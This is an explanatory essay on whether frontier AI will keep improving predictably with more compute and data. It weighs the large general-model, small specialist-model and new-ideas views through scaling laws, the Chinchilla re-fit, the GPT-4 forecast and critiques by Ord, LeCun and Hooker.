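# Will frontier AI keep improving predictably with more hardware and data? The large-model and specialist-model views

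## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. They write software, answer questions in most subjects and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. For more than a decade, developers have improved these models largely by building bigger neural networks and training them on more data with more hardware. The leading companies are building data centres because they expect this to continue. Forecasters disagree about whether it will, and about whether anyone can predict how much a given amount of hardware will improve a model.

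Suppose a developer gets ten times as much computing power as it used for its last model. It could train one much larger general model, or many smaller ones, each on data from a single field such as contract law, chip design or protein chemistry. On the large-model view, it is the large model that will advance the frontier, by an amount the developer can roughly predict before training. On the specialist view, the gains from larger models are shrinking, or will soon cost too much to pursue, and most further gains will come from the smaller models. On a third, new-ideas view, neither choice will bring much progress, because the current kind of model lacks something that neither size nor specialisation supplies. In practice developers do some of everything, so the disagreement is about where most of the gains will come from.

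### How developers make a model, and what it costs

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A "large" model has many parameters. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word.

Training starts with pretraining, the broadest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts all the parameters slightly, so that this token would have had a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a text of T tokens,

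loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t*, given all the tokens before it)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Lower is better, but no model gets to zero on real text, which is partly unpredictable.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model or running it. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

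training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction for a token, and about four more when the program works out how to adjust the parameters. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 35 days.

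Suppose this developer has ten times the compute, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it increases model size and data in equal proportion, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, which gives one model with about 316 billion parameters trained on about 63 trillion tokens. The same compute could train a thousand models with 10 billion parameters each, on 2 trillion tokens each. But a thousand fields surely don't each have 2 trillion tokens of their own, which is one reason people who want a specialist model often start from a general one instead of training from scratch.

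They do that by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task or field. Reinforcement learning (RL) also comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, and the training process rewards successful attempts. RL works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses when it runs, about two operations per parameter for each token. The 100-billion-parameter model would use 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer, and a hundred times as much if it produced 49,500 tokens of reasoning first.

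According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), more data and compute in pretraining drove frontier progress until mid-2024, and the largest gains since then have come from what developers do after pretraining. "More compute" can therefore now mean a larger network, more text, more RL or longer reasoning, and evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

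Users care about downstream performance, which is a model's score on an actual task, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of software bugs it fixes. Loss matters to them only as a predictor of that score.

### Three separate questions

People who say that "scaling works" may mean that someone who knows the inputs can predict roughly how a model will score. They may mean that size itself raises capability, so a bigger model would be better if nothing else changed. Or they may mean that breadth is necessary, so a model has to learn law, chemistry and code together to become the best at any one of them.

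A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Capability might rise smoothly because researchers keep finding better methods at a steady rate, and a forecaster who credited size could then predict the trend correctly but be wrong about its cause. Or size might cause the improvement without making it predictable enough to forecast. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), from the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, comes close to this second position. It says that existing skills may have improved predictably with scale, but that new abilities have also appeared in larger models without warning, and that detailed prediction will be difficult as long as many experts see capabilities arising this way. It also records a dispute over whether those abilities really "emerged" or whether the models were following instructions and matching patterns from their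 training data. Finally, a company might get steady, predictable improvement from enlarging a protein model trained on no English at all, with breadth contributing nothing.

The large-model view needs both predictability and size, and usually assumes breadth as well. The specialist view depends mostly on whether breadth matters. If a model needs training on many subjects to be good at tax law, a small tax model will do worse than a large general one, however good its tax data. But if tax law is mostly separate from other subjects, many of the general model's parameters are unnecessary for tax work.

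People often talk past one another because they treat evidence on one of these questions as if it settled all of them. For example, a smooth trend in benchmark scores supports predictability, but it doesn't show whether a narrower model would have done just as well on the tasks a particular buyer wants done.

### Large models can be narrow and small ones general

A model's size and its breadth are different properties, and much of the confusion about breadth comes from treating "large" and "general" as synonyms. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape into which a protein folds, has fewer than 100 million parameters. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, also works only on proteins, but it is a large specialist whose biggest version has 98 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from the same year, is a small generalist.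 It has 3.8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, and can respond to requests about history, code or recipes.

News that a firm has replaced a frontier model with a cheaper one is not necessarily evidence for the specialist view, because the cheaper model may be just as broad. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science treats general models slightly behind the frontier and "narrower, more specialised AI systems" as different options that firms might adopt.

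AlphaFold's developers trained it for one problem, but many other specialised systems are fine-tuned general models. *Future risks of frontier AI* notes that starting from a general model can make a specialised system quicker and cheaper to develop. A fine-tuned system gets part of its skill from the general model, so its success is evidence for the large-model view as well as the specialist one. AlphaFold is clearer evidence for the specialist view, but it may be unusual. The Office's 2026 report calls it an expert system for proteins and warns that its approach does not simply transfer to sciences with much scarcer training data.

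### The British government's map of the views

For its 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September that year. Paragraph 34 groups their opinions on how the models of the time might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at least as well as people at most cognitive tasks. Some expected more compute, data and money to keep producing breakthroughs with the existing architecture. Others thought such scaling inevitably has limits, and that keeping up the pace would take significant advances in architecture and algorithms, along with better hardware. A number of experts held views between these two.

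Nobody in that paragraph holds the specialist view, which is not very surprising because the question was about AGI, and a collection of narrow systems is a poor candidate for that. According to the next paragraph, scaling would probably falter if compute ran short even at the leading laboratories, the scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate performance to inputs) flattened out, good training data ran out, or adoption disappointed. The experts did not expect compute or data to hold back the next generation of models. The Office also notes that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally could not look inside the models. It does not say how many experts took each side, and a count from such a sample would be weak evidence anyway.

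In paragraph 53 the Office says that developers who concentrate on one application, using data from that application, could produce high-performing but narrow models from a variety of sources. It doesn't attribute this to a scarcity of data or compute. In the paper's second scenario for 2030, "AI disrupts the workforce", laboratories buy or synthesise datasets for particular tasks because they worry about running out of high-quality data. A shortage of data-centre capacity gives them another reason to prefer narrow AI, which needs less compute. The resulting systems automate work in many fields.

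In this scenario, the technology giants make their narrow systems by fine-tuning general base models, and smaller developers struggle to get the resources to compete. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the fuller version of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, gives this one 4 out of 5 for capability and gives 1 to the scenario in which AI disappoints, so the Office did not regard the turn to narrow models as a stall. According to the report, experts expect capable narrow systems to continue alongside general ones, partly because a system built for one task may be easier to fit into a business.

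By June 2026, the Government Office for Science had dropped the narrow scenario. It now names "Transformation Economy" as the nearest successor, but the systems in that scenario are general and can do most of what a remote worker can do. The table comparing the two editions includes an explanation for the higher adoption score but does not mention the change from narrow to general systems.

The main uncertainty in the new edition is speed. Its five scenarios fall into three trajectories for the years to 2030. In the first, progress slows because of limits on compute, limits of current architectures and a lack of good datasets for many specialised kinds of work. In the second, progress continues through scaling, more efficient algorithms and better software around the models. In the third, it accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research itself. The old disagreement over architecture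 remains in a short passage on AGI, which could come well after 2030 if it requires a major change of approach, or before 2030 if developers can scale and refine current techniques fast enough. The Office assigns no probabilities to these outcomes.

In the 2023 scenarios, general text was running out, possibly by 2026, and the laboratories turned to specialised data instead. In the 2026 scenarios, the estimate for public text has moved to some time before 2030, and a shortage of specialised data slows progress in the first trajectory. If that is right, the specialist route also has a supply problem. But these are scenarios for testing policy. We can learn something from the disappearance of the narrow scenario about how informed opinion in and around the British government moved in under three years, but little about the technology.

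### The new-ideas view

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of replacing present models. He left Meta to build what he calls world models at his own company, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in July. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence; Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) gives his reasoning. A language model essentially learns which word follows which. LeCun wants a system that builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next. His design for such a system is called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA.

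LeCun supports this by comparing the data that language models and children take in, as reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If vision delivers 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes (115 by straight multiplication) without reading anything. LeCun argues that text therefore leaves out most of what a mind learns from, and that adding more of it will not help much. The arithmetic is fine, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and text is far less repetitive. The comparison also gives a reason to train large models on video, which would be a form of scaling.

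His other argument is easier to test. In a podcast interview quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes a language model as a gigantic memory and retrieval system that does not invent new solutions. The Government Office for Science partly agrees. It reported in 2026 that general-purpose systems struggle to produce original insights but show emerging signs of progress. If that progress leads to a steady record of discoveries, it will undermine LeCun's claim.

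Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a more awkward dissenter for the large-model view because the idea was partly his. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with originally proposing that more parameters, data and compute would bring huge jumps in capability, and says he gradually moved away from that idea. According to the article, he now hypothesises that nobody yet knows what makes intelligence possible, including how reasoning and generalisation arise. In 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, which has disclosed little about its research beyond his statement that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

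In July 2026 Nvidia invested in Sutskever's company, SSI, and the two firms said the deal would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Sutskever is therefore in much the same position as the developer with ten times the compute. It is unclear what he will train with it, but a language model is one possibility, raised in August by Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). He evidently expects his new ideas to need a great deal of hardware, so at least his version of the new-ideas view is compatible with compute continuing to matter a lot.

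## The case for larger general models

The idea that Sutskever has moved away from is older than language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, made the historical case for it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation had proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. That helps for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, so much more becomes available that a simpler program outperforms the one with built-in knowledge.

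Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Kasparov, which disappointed the many researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later took over with even less human knowledge and more computation, and computer vision changed in the same way.

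Sutton's examples, such as chess programs, are all narrow systems, though. They favour learning and search over hand-written knowledge, and a small model that learns tax law from many tax documents also relies on learning. So the essay is much stronger evidence for the value of compute than for the value of breadth.

Sutton does not think language models are the general method that will win. According to the host's summary in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he believes these models can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture however far they scale the current one. Sutton has co-founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

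### The scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of Internet text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

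According to what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to the weak version, which he then attributed to DeepMind, researchers still need to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind before making each part very large. Sutskever's current position sounds closer to the weak version.

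Gwern explains how predicting text could lead to intelligence by tracing what a network learns as its error, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces it to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. By then the network has learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors concern such things as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. People's error is about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that a network would need to reason about causes and intentions to match them, since nothing simpler would improve its predictions any further.

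He argues similarly that a network memorises sums at first, because storing a table of them is easier than learning to add. But the Internet contains far too many sums to store in a table, and with enough data and training the simplest accurate predictor is one that adds.

Gwern says he never found this convincing before GPT-3. He thought the necessary text might not exist, the network might go on absorbing surface facts forever, or the architecture might saturate. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that the curves had not bent. His 2025 notes on that essay are more mixed. He had expected large image models to become robust against deliberately misleading inputs without further research, but now marks this as unproven. He had also expected models to learn continually once developers trained them on a live stream of data. He thinks the research still supports this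 but says nobody uses it in practice, so Sutton's complaint stands for now.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still holds something close to the strong version of this view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he says AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" is just a few years away. A listener's notes on the interview, *Dario Amodei*, trace his view to a 2017 hypothesis, the "big blob of compute". According to this hypothesis, progress comes from raw compute, the quality and range of the data, the length of training and the choice of objective, and clever techniques add very little.

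Anthropic, like its main competitors, sells access to large models, so a laboratory head who says that scaling works is also promoting a product. The largest data-centre companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2026). In the same interview, Amodei said his own company spends more cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. The laboratories have published formulas for the basic regularities, and outsiders have checked some of them, so the evidence for these doesn't rest on the laboratories' word alone.

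### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Amodei was one of the authors. When no other input was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in each of compute, parameters and data. For compute,

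loss = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute, spent in the most efficient way, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the tokens. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, which is about 0.966. The loss therefore falls by 3.4%, and the next doubling takes another 3.4% off what is left. The exponents for parameters and data are a little higher, 0.076 and 0.095. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the laws in these terms: each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

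These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. This is decent evidence for Amodei's view that cleverness matters little, at least in how a Transformer is arranged.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that this advice was wrong. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the training steps shrink, for runs of every length. Their measurements partway through long runs therefore understated how well a model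 would have performed if its schedule had been set to end there. When Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. Since one of the first practical results of the scaling laws was a much smaller model, "larger" in the large-model view has to mean more total compute, with data growing alongside model size.

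The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the scale of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

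1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Now multiply both inputs by ten, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Compute goes up a hundredfold. The parameter penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.2, and the data penalty by 10^0.28, about 1.9:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only about 6%. More compute cannot reduce E, and the reducible part, everything above E, falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. The average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, compared with 18.5% for a perfect predictor.

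These constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the coloured dots in one of the paper's plots and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, which the team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the old constants.

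| | Published constants: Chinchilla | Published constants: ten times both | Re-fit: Chinchilla | Re-fit: ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Reducible part | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

On the re-fit, the same hundredfold increase removes 56% of the reducible loss, similar to the half removed on the original fit. The two fits differ more in how much is left to gain afterwards, 0.12 or 0.07, because they have different values for the floor, E. Nobody can observe E directly, so any forecast of where pretraining gains run out depends heavily on a number that comes only from curve fitting.

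The re-fit also explains why size and data should grow together. For a fixed compute budget, the best split between size and data is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the re-fitted values of α and β, this exponent is −0.025, so a hundred times the compute lowers the best ratio by only about 11%.

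*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how far such a formula can be extrapolated, using Hoffmann's own data. The formula described the data well when it was fitted to all of the runs, but when it was fitted only to those that used less compute, its predictions for the runs that used more became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the worked example goes well beyond them, so the halving is an estimate and the second decimal place is not reliable.

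### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI tested a scaling law on GPT-4, its most expensive training run to that date. Tuning GPT-4 by trial and error at full size was impractical, so OpenAI designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale and used small models to forecast the large one. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the run began, it very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code that was not in the training data.

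OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed. The negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, fell roughly as a power law in compute. OpenAI fitted this curve using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It shows the result only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that the forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

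The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them so rarely that their pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. A forecast would be most useful for these problems, since they are the ones that only the new model might be able to solve. The forecast also didn't cover individual problems, because a model can get worse at a particular problem as it grows. The report describes no advance forecast for the professional exams that made GPT-4 famous, and OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become worse with scale and GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

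I would be a mistake to read this as a failure.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is impressive because it spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and used no partial results from the run. But it is a company's account of its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for pass rates and lets the number of attempts per problem vary, which gives forecasters some control over how predictable the score is. Working out how loss itself maps to task scores is harder.

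### The argument for breadth

In these formulas, N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, whatever the tokens are about. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code alone, they again found that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates. The case for general models therefore needs arguments beyond these formulas.

One argument for larger general models is that different fields share structure. Arithmetic, cause and effect, and the conventions of explanation turn up in invoices, chemistry papers and recipes, and a model that learns them from one source can use them on another. Varied training data also makes shortcuts that work only on narrow data fail. Gwern cites video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began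 to cope with new ones. This is good evidence for variety, but all the levels came from the same kind of game, and a big specialist dataset may be varied enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss fell on their web text, it also fell on books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant gap. This supports the argument only a little, because all the text was ordinary prose.

Another argument is that real work combines skills. A patent dispute over a drug requires chemistry, law and the ability to explain both to a client who is trained in neither. Separate specialist models could pass the work between them, but each would have to cover enough of the others' fields to make the right requests and detect wrong answers, so they would no longer be very narrow.

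The developer of a specialist model has to choose its field in advance, whereas a general model can take on tasks that nobody planned for. OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 specifically for the exams it took, but the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also beat the best systems with benchmark-specific training on six of seven academic benchmarks, although its training data included part of the training set for one of the six. It was still below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. These results strongly suggest that a general model can excel at some tasks, but we can't tell from them whether breadth or size was responsible, because GPT-4 had a great deal of both.

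Gwern acknowledges that training one model on many tasks has a drawback. Writing about Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on games, robotics, images and text, he says that such a model must memorise an enormous amount before more general abilities become worth learning. He had hoped a larger successor would show whether those abilities then appear. According to his 2025 notes, Google redirected DeepMind to language models after ChatGPT came out, and the question is still open.

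### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has produced impressive models but objects that it is a terribly inefficient way to get them. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the scaling laws' straight lines appear on logarithmic axes, which hide how fast the required compute grows. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050, or 1/20. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed rose that fast. Ord describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

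The worked example seems far more encouraging because a hundred times the compute halves the part of the loss above the floor, E. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so Ord is asking how much compute it takes to halve the total loss. With Hoffmann's constants, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below the floor of 1.69. Every hundredfold increase in compute halves only the part above the floor, so a millionfold increase would cut that part to about an eighth.

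Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to prefer measuring loss by its distance from the floor. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every text. The average loss goes up, because no model can predict random tokens, but the model is no worse at anything than before. Halving the total loss becomes harder or impossible even though the model's ability hasn't changed. They also wrote that their trends must eventually level off, since natural language is partly unpredictable too. So Ord's figure of a million is correct arithmetic on Kaplan's formula but a poor guide to what a developer gets for the money. His broader complaint still holds, because even when loss is measured from the floor, each halving takes a hundred times as much compute as the last one, and two halvings take ten thousand times as much as the starting model.

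Defenders of scaling reply that small changes in loss can mean large changes in ability. Gwern, who writes that "the last bits are deepest", gives the example of a 73-character sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit on average, so understanding the pronoun is worth only about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake at once. Errors such as forgetting that a character has died are rarer, and Gwern estimates that they contribute less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

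By that standard, the worked example is a big improvement. A fall of 0.12 in the loss is about 0.18 bits per token, equivalent to resolving one fifty-fifty guess every five or six tokens. But the improvement might come entirely from better guesses about names, dates and turns of phrase, with no gain in reasoning. Gwern's argument shows that a small fall in loss can include large gains in ability, and he cites GPT-3 as evidence that such gains do occur.

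Ord grants much of this. He writes that real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, possibly fast enough for each model to pay for the next. He thinks the scaling laws impressed Sutskever and Amodei because a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast. He also thinks the inefficiency of scaling is a reason to look for a better approach, since people learn without reading the whole Internet.

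However, the reply to Ord weakens the claim of predictability. If important abilities account for a ten-thousandth of a bit, a loss forecast can be accurate to two decimal places without showing whether the next model will have them. In 2020, Gwern extrapolated the loss of a hypothetical GPT-4 but wrote that he didn't know what capabilities the improvement would bring and wasn't aware of anyone who did.

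## The case for smaller specialised models

If each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last, buyers have good reason to ask whether a cheaper model would do. Supporters of small specialised models think it usually would. Their weaker claim is that small specialists will do most everyday AI work because they are cheap and good enough. Their much stronger claim is that small specialists will also get the best results, so that the most capable system for contract law, for example, will be a small model built for that purpose.

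A firm can act on the weak claim and still expect every breakthrough to come from a giant general model. Only the strong claim directly contradicts the large-model view, which is about the frontier. The weak claim could still undermine that view indirectly if cheap models took the revenue that pays for large ones.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes achieving "domain-specific superintelligence", meaning better-than-human performance in one field, with small language models trained on high-quality data about that field. Each model would work with explicit stores of knowledge, such as graphs of facts and the relations between them, and with separate reasoning software. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also recommends building the strongest possible specialists, and designing ways to coordinate them when a job needs several.

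In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make the weak claim about agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. They argue that small models should handle most of an agent's requests, with a large model in reserve for general reasoning and open-ended conversation.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave an early version of this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019). He expected AI to advance through a growing collection of services, each limited to a task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could become as capable as a general AI without any single agent that does everything. But a service in Drexler's sense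 can run on a model of any size. A translation service and a coding service may both call the same giant model, so his account is a better argument for narrow products than for small models.

### Small models that overtook large ones

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, has probably done the most to publicise the evidence that model size is overrated. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she objected to laws that use training compute to identify risky models, partly because small models kept outperforming much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. (The number before each "B" is the parameter count in billions.) People still cite these comparisons, although all four models are now outdated.

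Hooker also looked at two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over that period, the average score of each day's best model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. More and more of the larger models scored below the best small one.

She gives three causes. Developers learned to remove duplicates and poor text from their training data, which made up for having fewer parameters. They also found techniques that add little or no training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step and giving it documents to consult. Finally, new architectures changed how much performance a given amount of compute could produce. She accepts that making models larger has been the least risky way to improve them, but objects that developers and regulators treat it as the only way.

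The trouble with these comparisons is that they mix size with date and training recipe. Meta released Llama-3 8B in 2024, the year after Falcon 180B, and trained it on far more text. The training-compute approximation and the re-fitted Chinchilla formula give a rough idea of how much this matters:

| | Falcon 180B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.5 trillion | about 15 trillion |
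| Tokens per parameter | about 19 | about 1,900 |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.93 | 2.02 |

The formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon, because Llama's extra text doesn't make up for its small size. Llama's predicted loss is only a rough guess, because its ratio of tokens to parameters is so extreme. But if the formula is roughly right, Llama did better because of things the formula leaves out, such as better text and better training after pretraining. So Hooker is right that data and methods can outweigh a 22-fold difference in size. But the comparison can't show that size has stopped helping, because nobody trained a 180-billion-parameter model with Llama's data and methods.

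A fairer test is to hold the recipe fixed and change only the size. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored well above the small one released alongside it. *RM-R1* (2025) makes a similar comparison on a much narrower job, judging which of several answers is better. It applies one training procedure to models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the same family and averages the results over three benchmarks. The larger models scored higher and gained more from the training. Three sizes are not many, and the paper mentions two other families of judging models in which a version with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat one with 20 or 27 billion. Still, I expect a developer who has settled on a good recipe to do better with a bigger model in most cases.

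Hooker repeated her argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, she expects future progress to come from inference compute, synthetic data that developers can adjust as they go, and better interfaces between people and AI. The blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as saying that computer scientists' work is "interesting again" because gains from compute have become less reliable.

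Hooker now has a financial stake in this debate. In February 2026 her start-up, Adaption Labs, announced $50 million in seed funding (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). She told Kahn that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture". Her company wants models that adapt to each task without retraining. One method it is exploring keeps a large main model and selects small add-ons, each trained separately on a small dataset, to shape its answer to a particular question. Because this method still relies on a large general model, Hooker doesn't really hold the strong specialist claim, although she is a critic of size. Her search for new architectures also puts her partly in the new-ideas camp.

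### Common patterns first, rare ones later

Hooker also explains in the 2024 paper what developers gain by scaling up. Training reduces the average error, so a pattern influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears, and the model learns rare patterns late, as in Gwern's account. Small models already handle common patterns well, and larger models improve most on rare ones. If this is right, developers are using most of their additional compute to learn a small fraction of the data.

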